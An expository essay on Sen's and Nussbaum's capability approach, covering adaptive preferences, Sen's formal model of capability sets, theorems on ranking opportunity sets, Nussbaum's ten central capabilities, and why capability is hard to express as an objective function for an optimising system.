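# The capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum, and the problem of making human capability a computational objective

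## Why Sen and Nussbaum measure lives by what people can do and be

The capability approach is a framework in moral philosophy and economics for judging how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat well, read, travel, hold a job or take part in the life of their community. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher who won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1998, proposed it in 1979. Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who worked with him in the late 1980s and early 1990s, turned it into a theory of what governments owe to every person. The United Nations Development Programme draws on it when comparing countries, and philosophers have applied it to health, education, disability and the position of women.

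Sen came to the idea by criticizing existing measures of how well people were doing. Economists usually looked at income or utility, which covers pleasure, happiness and the satisfaction of desires. Sen thought a person could score well on either and still be living badly.

### The question of the 1979 lecture

Anyone who calls for equality has to say what should be equal. In his Stanford University lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) examined three answers. Utilitarians want the largest possible sum of utility, and they treat people equally by counting a gain the same whoever receives it. Another view is that everyone should end up with the same total utility. The American philosopher John Rawls instead judged advantage by a person's share of "primary goods", which any rational person presumably wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect.

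Sen tested the three answers on a simple case. Two people share a fixed income. One has a disability and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian moves income to whoever would gain more from the next unit, until both would gain equally from it. The pleasure-wizard therefore ends up with more money. The disabled person is worse off twice over, because he has less income and gets less utility from any given amount.

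An example with invented numbers shows how much the three answers differ. Let the total income be 100 units, and let utility rise with the square root of income, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The disabled person gets √y from an income of y, and the pleasure-wizard gets 2√y. Their combined utility is largest when the disabled person has 20 units and the pleasure-wizard has 80. Their utilities are equal when the disabled person has 80 and the pleasure-wizard has 20. Under Rawls's rule, the division doesn't depend on how much utility each person gets, so each receives 50.

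On this showing equal totals look like the humane choice. Sen then changed one detail. Suppose that the disabled person is content, because he has a cheerful disposition, or low aspirations, or a religious faith that promises him a reward after death. His total utility at an even split now matches the pleasure-wizard's, although an extra unit of income still does less for him. (In the numbers, this adds a constant of about 7.1 to his utility.)

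| Rule | Disabled person's share if he is unhappy | His share if he is content |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utility | 20 | 20 |
| Equal totals of utility | 80 | 50 |
| Equal primary goods | 50 | 50 |

Once he is content, none of the rules gives him more than half, even though he still cannot move about as the other person can. If he has a claim to extra help, it must rest on something other than utility or primary goods. Sen proposed that it rests on "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and join in the social life of the community.

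A utilitarian will favour disabled people where they gain more than others from extra income. Sen objected that nothing guarantees they will gain more, and that a utilitarian has no other reason to help them. His example does not show that disabled people always gain less, and he did not claim that it did.

Equalizing total utility raises a separate problem when full equality can't be achieved. The usual way to rank unequal distributions is to prefer the one whose worst-off person has more utility, and to break ties by looking at the next worst-off. By that rule, utilities of 3 and 2 are better than 4 and 1, and also better than 10 and 1, with no difference in urgency. A small gain for the worst-off person outweighs losses to others, however large the losses are and even if a million people bear them. Mixing the rule with the utilitarian sum to account for these losses would still use only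 facts about utility, which leave out the contented man's immobility.

Primary goods escape several of these complaints. Under Rawls's approach, someone who needs champagne and caviar to reach an ordinary level of happiness gets no extra income, though they would if total utility were equalised. Sen objected that Rawls focused on the goods themselves when he should have asked what they do for the people who hold them, and called this an element of "fetishism". Rawls argued in defence that hard cases such as disability can distract our moral judgement by arousing pity for people distant from us. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that the problem extends well beyond them, because people's needs differ with their health, climate, working conditions and body size.

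Rawls also had a more principled worry, that a state which measures what citizens achieve seems to need its own view of the good life, while general-purpose resources let them pursue whatever life they think good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen answers that two people with the same goals and resources may have very different chances of reaching those goals, so equal resources are less neutral than they look. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle who should decide which opportunities matter, and Sen and Nussbaum disagree about that.

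### Learning to want little

In a later pair of lectures, *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) argued that what happens to the imagined contented man in the earlier lecture also happens to whole groups of people who live in hardship. Wanting what one has no chance of getting leads to disappointment, so people who are poor or subordinate limit their desires to what they can expect. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. Sen's examples include the slave, the long-unemployed worker and the housewife who has accepted her place, who may each get most of what they want because they have learned to want so little.

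This makes satisfaction a poor measure where one is most needed. Researchers who compare two people by how far their desires are fulfilled will underestimate the gap between their lives, and a government that sends help to the dissatisfied will miss those who have given up hope. Sen still counted happiness among the things that make a life go well, and he accepted that desires offer some evidence of what people value. But he argued that a person can go on valuing something after learning to be happy without it.

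That distinction also matters for the charge of paternalism. A utilitarian may ask what right anyone has to overrule people's own utility. Sen answered that pleasure and desire are not judgements, and that a person's considered judgement of her own life may differ from both. It is paternalistic for an outsider to reject that judgement, but not to decline to infer it from how contented she is.

Health surveys offer some evidence of how far people's reports of their health can differ from their actual condition. Sen (2002), in *Health*, an editorial in the *BMJ*, contrasted patients' perceptions of their health with outside observation. He pointed out that, judged by the illness people report, the United States would be less healthy than the Indian states of Kerala and Bihar, and Bihar, with its poor provision, would be the healthiest of the three. *Do people with different sociodemographic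 backgrounds value their health differently?* describes a similar pattern within India, where surveys show richer people reporting more illness than poorer people, although poorer people have higher mortality. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same individuals and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease.

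Some of this distortion comes from ignorance rather than adaptation, since a man who has never had his blood pressure taken cannot report that it is high. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's assessment of their overall health reliably predicts mortality, so self-reports are not useless. The surveys give good reason to distrust comparisons between people in very different circumstances, but they do not show how much of the distortion comes from people having lowered their hopes.

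### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

Sen thought that judging lives by income and possessions instead of satisfaction was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. He imagined two poor people, one a little richer than the other. The richer one buys and eats more food but is more undernourished, because he has a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease. It would be odd to say that he has the higher standard of living, since nourishment is what counts and food is a means to it.

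In Sen's vocabulary, a functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being nourished, reading or getting about town. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, as opposed to a merely formal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the case of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there.

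Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning. The standard illustration is a bicycle, which improves different people's mobility by very different amounts. A healthy adult who learned to ride as a child gains a great deal of mobility from it, while someone who never learned, or whose impairment prevents riding, gains little or none. These are personal conditions. A woman who rides well may live where custom forbids women to cycle, which is a social condition, and a town without decent roads is an environmental one. Someone without legs might even be delighted to own the bicycle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but would still lack transport. Neither a list of that person's possessions nor a survey of their happiness would reveal this lack.

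Social conditions can also mean that a person needs more goods to achieve the same functioning. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) borrowed Adam Smith's example of eighteenth-century England, where custom had made leather shoes a necessity and a poor person without them would be ashamed to appear in public. The functioning, appearing in public without shame, can be the same in two societies but require more goods in one of them. Sen therefore held that poverty has an absolute core, even though the income needed to escape it varies with the wealth of one's neighbours.

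Functionings are easier to observe than capabilities, but people with the same functionings can differ in what they are able to do. Sen describes two people who are starving and equally undernourished. One is too poor to buy food, while the other is religious and has chosen to fast. Only the second could eat tomorrow. Sen uses the term "capability set" for all the combinations of functionings a person could achieve, of which the person will live only one. A doctor could not detect the difference between these two people by weighing them and testing their blood, because the difference lies in what else each could have done.

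### Well-being and agency

The person who fasts may do so for religious reasons that have little to do with his own welfare. Sen separates a person's well-being from what he calls agency, the pursuit of whatever goals the person has, including goals that do the person no good. Someone who dies fighting successfully for a cause has achieved a great deal as an agent, without a matching gain in well-being. Helping a friend may make the helper feel better, which adds to the helper's well-being, and Sen calls this motive sympathy. People also often help when doing so leaves them worse off overall, and he calls that motive commitment.

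Choices are therefore an unreliable guide to well-being. If a volunteer accepts a dangerous posting, an economist who infers that it must be good for her confuses what she wants to bring about with what benefits her. An official who forbids the posting to protect her welfare makes the different mistake of ignoring her agency. Sen holds that the freedom to live well and the freedom to put something else first both matter, and that more of one can mean less of the other.

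### Nussbaum's theory of minimum justice

Sen deliberately left open which capabilities matter most, but Nussbaum thought a theory of justice had to specify them. Her theory starts from human dignity, whereas Sen's starts from freedom. She lists ten central capabilities that a life worthy of that dignity requires, among them bodily health, practical reason and play. For each she proposes a threshold, the minimum level to which everyone is entitled, and she holds governments and the relevant international institutions responsible for securing it. A shortfall in any of the ten is an injustice in its own right, which leaves governments little room to trade one capability against another. The theory covers only part of justice because it does not say how to distribute what lies above the thresholds. Even so, the thresholds are high enough that no country yet meets them, according to the Internet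 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Nussbaum has suggested that Finland may come close.

### From a way of judging to an objective function

Sen and Nussbaum wrote for people who deliberate, such as voters, officials and philosophers. A computer that has to choose among actions needs more explicit instructions. An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which an optimising system tries to make as large as possible. For example, a route planner might give higher scores to routes that take fewer minutes, then compare many routes and return the one with the highest score. A system that learns makes small changes to its own settings and keeps those that raise the score.

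Such a system needs the number to choose between options. Without it, a program that could improve either a person's health or her reading has no basis for choosing one. Omissions are therefore dangerous, because anything left out of the number cannot affect the choice. A route planner that scores routes only by travel time will send traffic past a school to save ten seconds.

Already in his 1979 lecture, Sen remarked that an index of basic capabilities could be the thing to equalise, or could work as utility does for a utilitarian, with each claim judged by how much it would add to the index. He also called constructing the index a serious problem and expected the weights to depend on the culture. He sounded warier by 1985, when he described a conflict between keeping the complexity of people's lives in view, for relevance, and leaving it out, for usability. He regarded the overall ranking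 of lives as secondary to the separate functionings and capabilities that make them up, and thought it acceptable to leave some pairs of lives unranked.

The problem is whether anyone can write human capability as an objective function without losing what made it a better measure than income or satisfaction. A score built from observed functionings would treat someone who fasts the same as someone who starves. A score built from resources would ignore conversion factors. One built from reported satisfaction would bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, and a system could raise its score by teaching people to want less. Even with good measures of each capability, adding them into one total would let a large gain in one offset a loss that leaves someone below Nussbaum's threshold in another.

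## Capability as a set of options and how such sets are compared

Scoring capability requires a description of it that is exact enough to calculate with. Sen gave one in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). His description starts with the goods a person owns and builds up to the lives open to her.

### Sen's formal model

A bundle of goods, x, lists how much a person has of each good. People want goods for their properties, so a function c turns the bundle into a list of characteristics, c(x). Bread supplies calories, protein and taste, and a bicycle supplies transport. This function is the same for everybody, because a loaf contains the same number of calories whoever owns it.

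People differ in what they can do with those characteristics. Sen gives each person a set F of "utilisation functions", each representing one way she could use what she has. If she chooses f from this set, her functionings are b = f(c(x)). Here b is a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one entry for each functioning, such as how well nourished she is or how far she travels. Conversion factors enter the model through F. An illness or a missing road reduces what she gets from some patterns of use and rules out others.

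A person also has some choice over her goods. Let X stand for all the bundles she could acquire with her income and entitlements. Her capability set is then

Q = { f(c(x)) : f in F, x in X }

Q contains every vector of functionings she could reach by choosing a bundle from X and a way of using it from F.

Q does not determine which vector is best, so Sen needs a separate valuation of functionings. *Sen on well being* (2011), a commentary on the monograph, treats the choice of relative values as one of the central problems of his approach. *Is the Capability Approach a useful tool for decision aiding* (Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs, 2021) builds on Sen's ideas to propose a model of individual welfare, as a first step towards measuring what a population loses when a shared resource is damaged. Alex London and Hoda Heidari have extended Sen's model to cover help from AI systems.

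A small example with invented numbers illustrates the model. Ada and Bea each have ten coins a week. One coin buys either a loaf of bread or a return bus ticket to town, where a college runs classes five days a week. One loaf nourishes Ada for a day, but Bea needs two because an illness stops her absorbing much of what she eats. The table gives the most days a week each can be properly nourished, depending on how many classes she attends.

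| Classes attended | Ada's well-fed days | Bea's well-fed days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |

Ada and Bea have the same resources, and the things they buy have the same characteristics. But Ada can choose any combination open to Bea, as well as others that Bea can't, so we can tell that Ada has the larger capability set without weighing food against education.

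### Things a person can do, but not together

The table would be simpler but misleading if it recorded only the best score that each woman could reach on each functioning. Ada would have 7 well-fed days and 5 classes, and Bea 5 and 5. Ada cannot eat properly all week and also attend every class, because that would cost twelve coins. Bea would appear to be two days of food behind Ada, but if both attend every class the gap is three days.

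Cora has the same health and income as Ada, plus a free bus pass. Her best scores are also 7 and 5, but unlike Ada, she can achieve both at once. Two people can therefore have the same best scores but different capability sets. This also happens whenever two activities compete for a person's time or money. A mother may be able to take a paid job or look after her child, but not both. A survey with separate questions about work and care will record both capabilities but not that she has to choose between them.

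If Nussbaum's thresholds were seven well-fed days and five classes, Ada could meet either one but not both. A government that checked each entitlement separately would wrongly report that she had everything she was owed.

Like the two undernourished people in Sen's example, Ada and Bea might do the same things and still have different sets of options. If Ada gave three coins a week to charity, both women might attend every class and eat properly on only two days. A researcher who saw only that week would have to infer the rest of Ada's set from her income and health, ask her what else she could have done, or look at how people in similar circumstances live. All three methods rest on assumptions about weeks Ada did not live, and the researcher cannot check them by having her live the same week again.

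### Why three plausible axioms lead to counting

Suppose the council then gives Bea a free bus pass and two extra coins. She can now eat properly on six days and attend every class, which Ada cannot do. Ada can still eat properly on all seven days, which Bea cannot do. Neither set of options contains the other, so comparing them requires a further rule.

Economists have studied such rules by treating a set as a list of options from which the person will pick one. An option might be a whole vector of functionings or something as simple as a car. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked which rankings of finite sets satisfy three axioms:

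- *No-choice indifference.* Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- *Expansion.* A set of two options offers more freedom than a set containing only one of them.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom, or whether they tie.

A further assumption is that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Only one ranking satisfies all these assumptions: a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets with equally many options tie.

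*Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), proves the theorem by induction on the size of the sets, but a series of swaps shows more simply why it holds. No-choice indifference implies that option a on its own ties with option c on its own. Independence preserves this tie as the same further options are added to both sides, one at a time. Replacing one option in a set with another therefore never changes how much freedom the set offers. Since enough replacements will turn any set into any other set of the same size, all sets of equal size tie.

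For sets of different sizes, expansion ranks f and g together above f alone. As before, the same further options can be added to both sets, and by independence the ranking holds. Adding any option to a set therefore improves it. By transitivity, a larger set ranks above every smaller one.

If we count each combination of well-fed days and classes as one option, Ada has 45 and Bea, after the council's help, has 42. But the ranking depends on how finely the researcher divides the options. Suppose he records only whether a woman eats properly on at least six days and whether she attends every class. Bea can then reach all four combinations of yes and no, and Ada can reach three, so the ranking reverses even though neither woman's life has changed.

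If the functionings vary continuously, each set contains infinitely many options, so sets cannot be compared by counting. Pattanaik and Xu later gave axioms for this case, which comparing sets by volume satisfies. Using volume avoids the arbitrary division into units but still requires a numerical scale for each functioning. Self-respect has no obvious scale, unlike days of good food, and stretching part of a scale can change which set has the larger volume.

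### A red car, a blue car and a train

Near-duplicate options show where the argument for counting goes wrong. Suppose a commuter could get to work by a red car, an otherwise identical blue car, or a train. No-choice indifference seems harmless here, since someone who can only take the red car has no more choice than someone who can only take the train. Expansion is harder to accept, because adding the blue car to the red one gives the commuter very little, but it requires only some gain, however small.

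The problem comes from independence. The red car alone ties with the train alone, so if the blue car is added to each set, independence requires the two cars to tie with the blue car and the train. Most people would say that a car and a train give a commuter more freedom than two cars. How much freedom the blue car adds depends on what is already in the set, and independence doesn't allow for that.

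Pattanaik and Xu called counting "naive" in the summary of their paper and did not recommend it. Their theorem is more useful as a warning, since anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to reject an axiom that looked reasonable. The warning also applies to a computer program designed to maximise the number of options or attainable goals, because it could raise its score by offering people more colours of car.

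Sen rejected no-choice indifference. In his example, he wants to walk home from his office. In one case he may walk but not hop on one leg, and in the other he may hop but not walk. Each case leaves him one option, so the axiom treats them as equal in freedom, which Sen thought absurd. He held that nobody can judge a person's effective freedom without considering what the person prefers. The same reasoning counts against expansion, since permission to hop adds nothing of value for someone who can already walk.

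A defender of the axiom can reply that Sen's objection is about how much a person's options are worth, not how much choice the person has. Someone who must walk and someone who must hop both have no choice, even if the walker is luckier. This seems right about the word "choice", but it does not help a theory of capability, which is about people's opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value and so has to account for what the options are worth.

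### Valuing the options

One remedy is to value a set by its best option, judged by the person's own preferences. A set that includes walking then ranks above a set with only hopping. Adding a second car or the option of hopping doesn't raise a set's value if the set already has an option at least as good. Economists usually value a consumer's budget this way.

This rule ignores every option except the best one. Suppose someone takes away the food of the religious man who fasts. The option he ranks highest is still open to him, so by this rule he has lost nothing. One could reply that fasting means declining food one could have eaten, so the option disappears along with the food. Sen describes some functionings in this way. But then the value of an option depends on what else the set contains, and the set can no longer be judged by its best option alone.

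Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, applies the problem of adaptive preferences to freedom. He points out that if freedom meant only getting what one prefers, a prisoner could free himself by coming to prefer prison. He concludes, as Sen does, that a free person must be able to get whichever option she might prefer, not only the one she actually prefers.

David Kreps, an economist, offered a reason to value options that a person does not now expect to take. People often settle what will be open to them before they know what they will want. Kreps supposed that the future may turn out in several ways, called states. In each state s, which has probability p(s), the person picks whatever is then best for her. The value of a set A is the average of these best outcomes, weighted by probability:

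V(A) = Σ p(s) × (the highest utility in state s of any option in A)

Suppose the commuter has a 0.8 probability of being able to drive next year, but may have a back injury that prevents it. A car is worth 10 to her if she can drive and 0 if she cannot. The train is worth 4 if she can drive and 6 if she cannot. The red car alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Adding the blue car adds nothing, while adding the train raises the value to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The formula handles near-duplicates well, and it also gives no value to the option of hopping for someone who will always prefer to walk.

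Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking of sets fits this formula, for some choice of states, probabilities and utilities, exactly when it meets two conditions. First, a set must be at least as good as any of its subsets. Second, if adding B to A does not improve A, adding B must still not improve it after A has gained other options. These conditions are weak. A ranking without ties meets the second automatically, so it fits the formula as long as it never penalises extra options. The theorem therefore does not determine which future preferences to consider or how probable they are, and a computer would need both.

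Flexibility is also a narrower idea than freedom as Sen understands it. The formula gives extra options value only because the person may come to want them. If the fasting man is certain that he will keep his faith, removing his food still does not reduce the value of his options by this measure.

Barberà and Birgit Grodal considered a different uncertainty, about whether an option will still be available at the time of choice. For example, a diner who books a table may know the menu but not which dishes will have run out. Under this uncertainty, a blue car that duplicates a red one is still worth something because the red one may break down, so a rule for comparing sets of options should not always ignore duplicates.

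Another approach is to reward diversity, for example by grouping similar options and counting the groups. Two cars then count once, while a car and a train count twice. This rule needs a definition of similarity, as Barberà and colleagues note, and a good one is hard to find. A small car resembles a slightly larger one, which resembles one larger still, and a long enough series ends with a lorry. Somebody has to decide where one group stops and the next begins, and that decision depends on which differences matter to people.

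Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that only options worth choosing should count towards a person's freedom. They called an option significant if a reasonable person in her position might rank it strictly above everything else in the set, whatever her own preferences. In their view, adding an option should increase freedom if the option is significant and leave it unchanged otherwise.

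Both principles are attractive, but they conflict with no-choice indifference. Suppose that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Walking is significant, so being able to walk or hop is better than being able only to hop. Being able only to hop ties with being able only to walk, by no-choice indifference. Being able only to walk ties with being able to do either, because hopping is insignificant. It follows that the set containing both options is better than itself, which is a contradiction.

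The contradiction comes from two different reasons for valuing freedom. One, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that choosing develops a person's judgement. The other is that more options may include better ones. Sugden observed that these reasons can conflict. Someone facing three careers that seem about equally good has to think hard about what she wants. If a fourth, plainly superior career becomes available, she has a better option but less need to deliberate.

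Pattanaik and Xu later borrowed the idea of reasonable preferences for two counting rules. The simpler rule counts the options that some reasonable person would rank at the top of the set. This removes the pointless extras, but a person who can only hop still scores one, the same as a person who can walk. The other rule, which compares two sets, corrects this by also removing an option if every reasonable person would prefer something in the other set, so hopping scores zero against walking.

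However, the corrected rule can rank sets in a circle. Suppose Set A contains three jobs, each of which some reasonable person would pick from the three. Set B contains two jobs in another line of work, which some reasonable people love and others rank below everything else. Set C contains one job, which every reasonable person prefers to all three jobs in A. With suitable preferences, A beats B three to two, B beats C two to one, and C beats A one to zero, so a computer that kept moving to the better set would never stop. Barberà and colleagues list the rule among the orderings, which would exclude such circles, but their definition allows this one.

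### Putting freedom and preference into one ranking

A ranking might use both the number of options and the quality of the best option, if both matter. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rules that put one of them first and use the other to break ties. If quality comes first, a set with only one job ranks above a set of a thousand good jobs whenever that one job is very slightly better than the best of the thousand. A rule that puts number first ranks two miserable jobs above one excellent job. Both rules are complete and transitive, but neither is a sensible guide to policy.

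Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen (not Amartya) found a family of rules that allow trade-offs between the size of a set and the quality of its best option. Each set gets points for the number of options it contains and for the number of all conceivable options that are no better than its best one. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each number, and many comparisons depend on that decision.

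One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank one set above another only if it does at least as well on both the number and the quality of its options, and better on at least one. This gives a partial order, which leaves many pairs of sets unranked. Sen had already accepted gaps of this kind in comparisons of people's lives. A program that has to act needs another rule for choosing between unranked sets.

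Nicolas Gravel ranked pairs rather than sets, each pair consisting of the option a person chose and the set she chose it from. Such a ranking can distinguish between someone who chooses a job from among many and someone who takes the same job because there is no other. Gravel proved that, on a certain interpretation of freedom and with some further conditions, no transitive ranking can satisfy both the axioms that give weight to freedom and those that give weight to preference.

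Barberà and colleagues think that the result is less damaging than it first appears. Gravel assumed that one set offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything in the other and more. Few people would accept the implication that a choice among a hundred careers gives no more freedom than a single job that is not on the list. Number and quality are also not incompatible in general, since the rules of Bossert and his co-workers, and of Dutta and Sen, combine them in transitive rankings, but it is difficult to find a combination that anyone has good reason to adopt.

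Another complication is that one person's options can depend on another's. If the college has one place left, either Ada or Bea could take it, but not both. The economist Kaushik Basu noticed that it is then unclear what a person's set contains, because what she can get depends on what other people do. A program that added up everyone's options separately would count the place twice.

Gravel, Jean-François Laslier and Alain Trannoy studied a society in which only a limited number of people can have each option. They assumed that a set always offers more freedom than any smaller part of it, and that merely reallocating options cannot give everyone more freedom. It follows that one can assign each option a fixed weight and measure a person's freedom by adding up the weights of her options. This sum is easy to compute, but because the weights are fixed, a blue car adds as much to the measured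 freedom of a woman who already owns a red one as to that of a woman with no transport.

### Cohen's objection to the word "capability"

All these rankings are based on the assumption that the thing to value is a set of options. The philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned whether Sen's own examples supported this. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, a commentary on Sen's 1979 lecture, Cohen (1990) agreed that egalitarians should look at what goods do for people, rather than at the goods themselves or the resulting utility. But he thought Sen had used one name for several different things.

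Food gives an adult the ability to nourish herself, and if she uses that ability, she also ends up nourished. Some goods benefit people who exercise no ability. A baby is nourished when its parents feed it, and a programme that kills mosquitoes protects people from malaria while they sleep. Cohen called all these results "midfare", because they come after a person has the goods and before she gets any utility from them. He saw capability as only part of midfare. He thought that Sen, by calling all of it capability, made well-being sound like the reward of constant effort, an "athletic" picture of life.

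Cohen's argument and Sen's answer are the opening chapters of a book on the quality of life from UNU-WIDER, a research institute of the United Nations University. Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism. He argued that a person's freedom can increase without her exercising control herself, if others bring about what she would have chosen. People would choose to live without malaria, so a public programme that eradicates it increases their freedom. He had earlier made the same point about an unconscious patient whose doctors respect her known wish to avoid a certain treatment. She makes no choice at the time, but what happens to her still depends on what she wants.

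Pettit defends this reply but adds two conditions. People must get an outcome because they would have chosen it, not by luck, and they must have been able to get the alternative had they preferred it. The patient's case meets these conditions if the doctors would have treated her had she wished it. The mosquito programme is more doubtful, since the council would have drained the marsh whatever any one resident preferred. Pettit also distinguishes a capability from the mere prospect of functioning well, which other people may impose on someone. By that distinction, many residents seem to have gained a prospect of good health and not a capability, which is close to what Cohen had said. The baby is a harder case still, because it has no preferences about diet.

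The mosquito programme also raises the same problem as the example of walking and hopping. Before the programme, a villager could live only with a high risk of malaria, and afterwards only with a low one. She had one option each time, so a measure that only counts options shows no improvement. To register the improvement, the measure has to take the value of the options into account. An objective function would have to credit good results that nobody chose as well as choices that people can make.

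Pettit adds a condition that Sen did not state, which is that a person's freedom to choose must not depend on someone else's favour. If a woman can travel only because her husband happens to be indulgent, she can choose to go or to stay, but he may withdraw his permission tomorrow, and she has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit denies that this amounts to freedom. Yet her capability set, if it lists only what she can do today, could be identical to that of a woman who needs nobody's permission. Similarly, Barberà and colleagues compare two men who cannot become footballers, one because of a physical impairment and the other because the state bars black players. The same career is missing from both men's sets, so the injustice to the second man cannot be seen by comparing them.

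## Which capabilities count and who decides

A capability set shows what a person can do, but not which of those things matter. Nussbaum proposes a list of ten that do, while Sen has reasons for refusing to endorse any list as final.

### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, gives the ten as follows, here in shortened form:

1. *Life:* living to the end of a life of normal length.
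2. *Bodily health:* having good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. *Bodily integrity:* moving about freely, being safe from assault, and having choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. *Senses, imagination and thought:* using one's mind, with the education and freedom of expression that this takes.
5. *Emotions:* loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
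6. *Practical reason:* working out what is good and planning one's life.
7. *Affiliation:* living with other people and caring about them, and having the social basis for self-respect.
8. *Other species:* living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. *Play:* laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. *Control over one's environment:* taking part in politics, and owning property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

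The fourth and sixth entries on Nussbaum's list both concern thinking. The fourth, senses, imagination and thought, includes reasoning in a "truly human" way, which she describes as "informed and cultivated by an adequate education". The sixth, practical reason, is the narrower ability "to form a conception of the good" and to reflect critically on how to plan one's own life. A woman who is excellent at algebra but whose family decides where she lives and whom she marries has much of the fourth capability and little of the sixth.

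Nussbaum also distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later training possible. Internal capabilities are developed traits, such as skills, confidence and physical fitness. Combined capabilities, which are what Sen means by capabilities, are internal capabilities together with the social, political and economic conditions needed to use them. The woman who lives 200 kilometres from a polling station may know a great deal about the candidates, so she has the internal capability to vote but not the combined one. A country that teaches its citizens to argue about politics and then jails them for doing so also fails them by denying them the combined capability.

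The distinction matters for measurement because tests mostly detect internal capabilities. A reading test can show that a girl has learned to read, but not whether she is allowed to keep a book. Nussbaum's thresholds apply to combined capabilities and do not depend on talent. People who need more help to reach a threshold should get more.

### From dignity to a threshold

Her argument for the list runs from human dignity to the duties of governments:

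1. All human beings who are capable of some active striving have equal dignity.
2. Equal dignity entitles them to equal respect from laws and institutions.
3. Some living conditions allow a life worthy of that dignity, and others do not.
4. A life worthy of it requires at least an ample level of each of the ten capabilities.
5. Governments have the job of making people able to pursue a dignified and minimally flourishing life.

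Nussbaum concludes that a decent political order must bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten capabilities. The first premise of her argument leaves out people in a permanent vegetative state and babies born without most of the brain. It includes people with severe cognitive disabilities, although someone else may have to exercise some capabilities for them, such as by voting on their behalf.

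The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the idea of dignity is too vague to support that premise alone. Nussbaum admits this and asks for a detailed argument about each item on the list. She defends the inclusion of play by pointing out that many women work all day at a job and then do the housework and look after children and elderly relatives. This damages their health, their friendships and their chances of taking part in politics. She adds that play is itself part of a worthwhile life. This is a good case for free time, but someone could accept it, along with the first three premises, and still think a lack of play is less serious than a lack of food.

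Even a vague idea of dignity can lead to different policies than a concern with satisfaction would. A child with Down syndrome might be content without schooling. But Nussbaum notes that the court cases that opened public schools to children with cognitive disabilities relied at crucial points on dignity, because a school that neglects a child's mind fails to respect her, even if she is content.

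Equal dignity does not always require equal capabilities. Decent housing may be enough for a family even if the neighbours have a bigger house. But a country that gave women half as many votes as men would insult them, so the threshold for voting has to be equality. Nussbaum says the same of religious freedom. For other capabilities, she leaves each nation to set the threshold, within limits, through its constitution, courts and legislature. A threshold can be too high for any country to meet or too low to satisfy what dignity requires. Some poor countries could not pay for even a modest minimum by themselves. In her earlier essay *Human Rights and Human Capabilities*, Nussbaum treats the minimum as owed to everyone in the world, with the duties shared among nations, international bodies, companies, charities and individuals.

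Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special position because she thinks they organise the other eight capabilities. Practical reason, the chance to plan one's life, lets a person choose and order the functionings that the other capabilities make possible. It also affects how a government should provide everything else. Officials who feed people well but give them no say over their diet or health treat adults like infants. Affiliation matters in a similar way, since a job that isolates or degrades the worker does not fully secure the capability to work, and health care without privacy is also inadequate.

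This makes the list awkward to turn into a score. If practical reason were one of ten numbers added together, a programme that fed people without consulting them could lose a few points for practical reason and still get full marks for health, even though in Nussbaum's view it would have fallen short on health too.

### Why a surplus cannot make up a shortfall

Nussbaum holds that the capabilities differ in kind, so a nation cannot meet the need for one by supplying a large amount of another or by handing out money. Suppose a constitution protects religious freedom and the police close a woman's temple. She has a claim against the government even if she is otherwise healthy, well fed and secure.

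The size of a loss also does not show whether it is an injustice. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, notes that some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. She still regards voting as an entitlement and riding without a helmet as a minor matter. An economist who added up what people would pay could easily rank the two freedoms the other way.

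Nussbaum calls a choice tragic when two entitlements conflict and every option wrongs someone. Poor parents in India may need a child's wages to survive, so either the family goes hungry or the child misses school. Cost-benefit analysis may identify the less bad option, but Nussbaum thinks it doesn't show that nobody in a fully just society would have to suffer such a loss.

Nussbaum wants governments to ask how to prevent choices such as the one parents face between a child's schooling and the child's wages. Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the wages a child gave up. Nussbaum says the programme virtually wiped out illiteracy there, which is a large claim for one policy, since the state had invested in schools for generations. India's Supreme Court later required all government schools to provide the meal. An optimising system usually takes the available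 actions as given and picks the best of them. In the parents' case, it might rightly recommend sending the child to work, but its score would not show that the child had been wronged.

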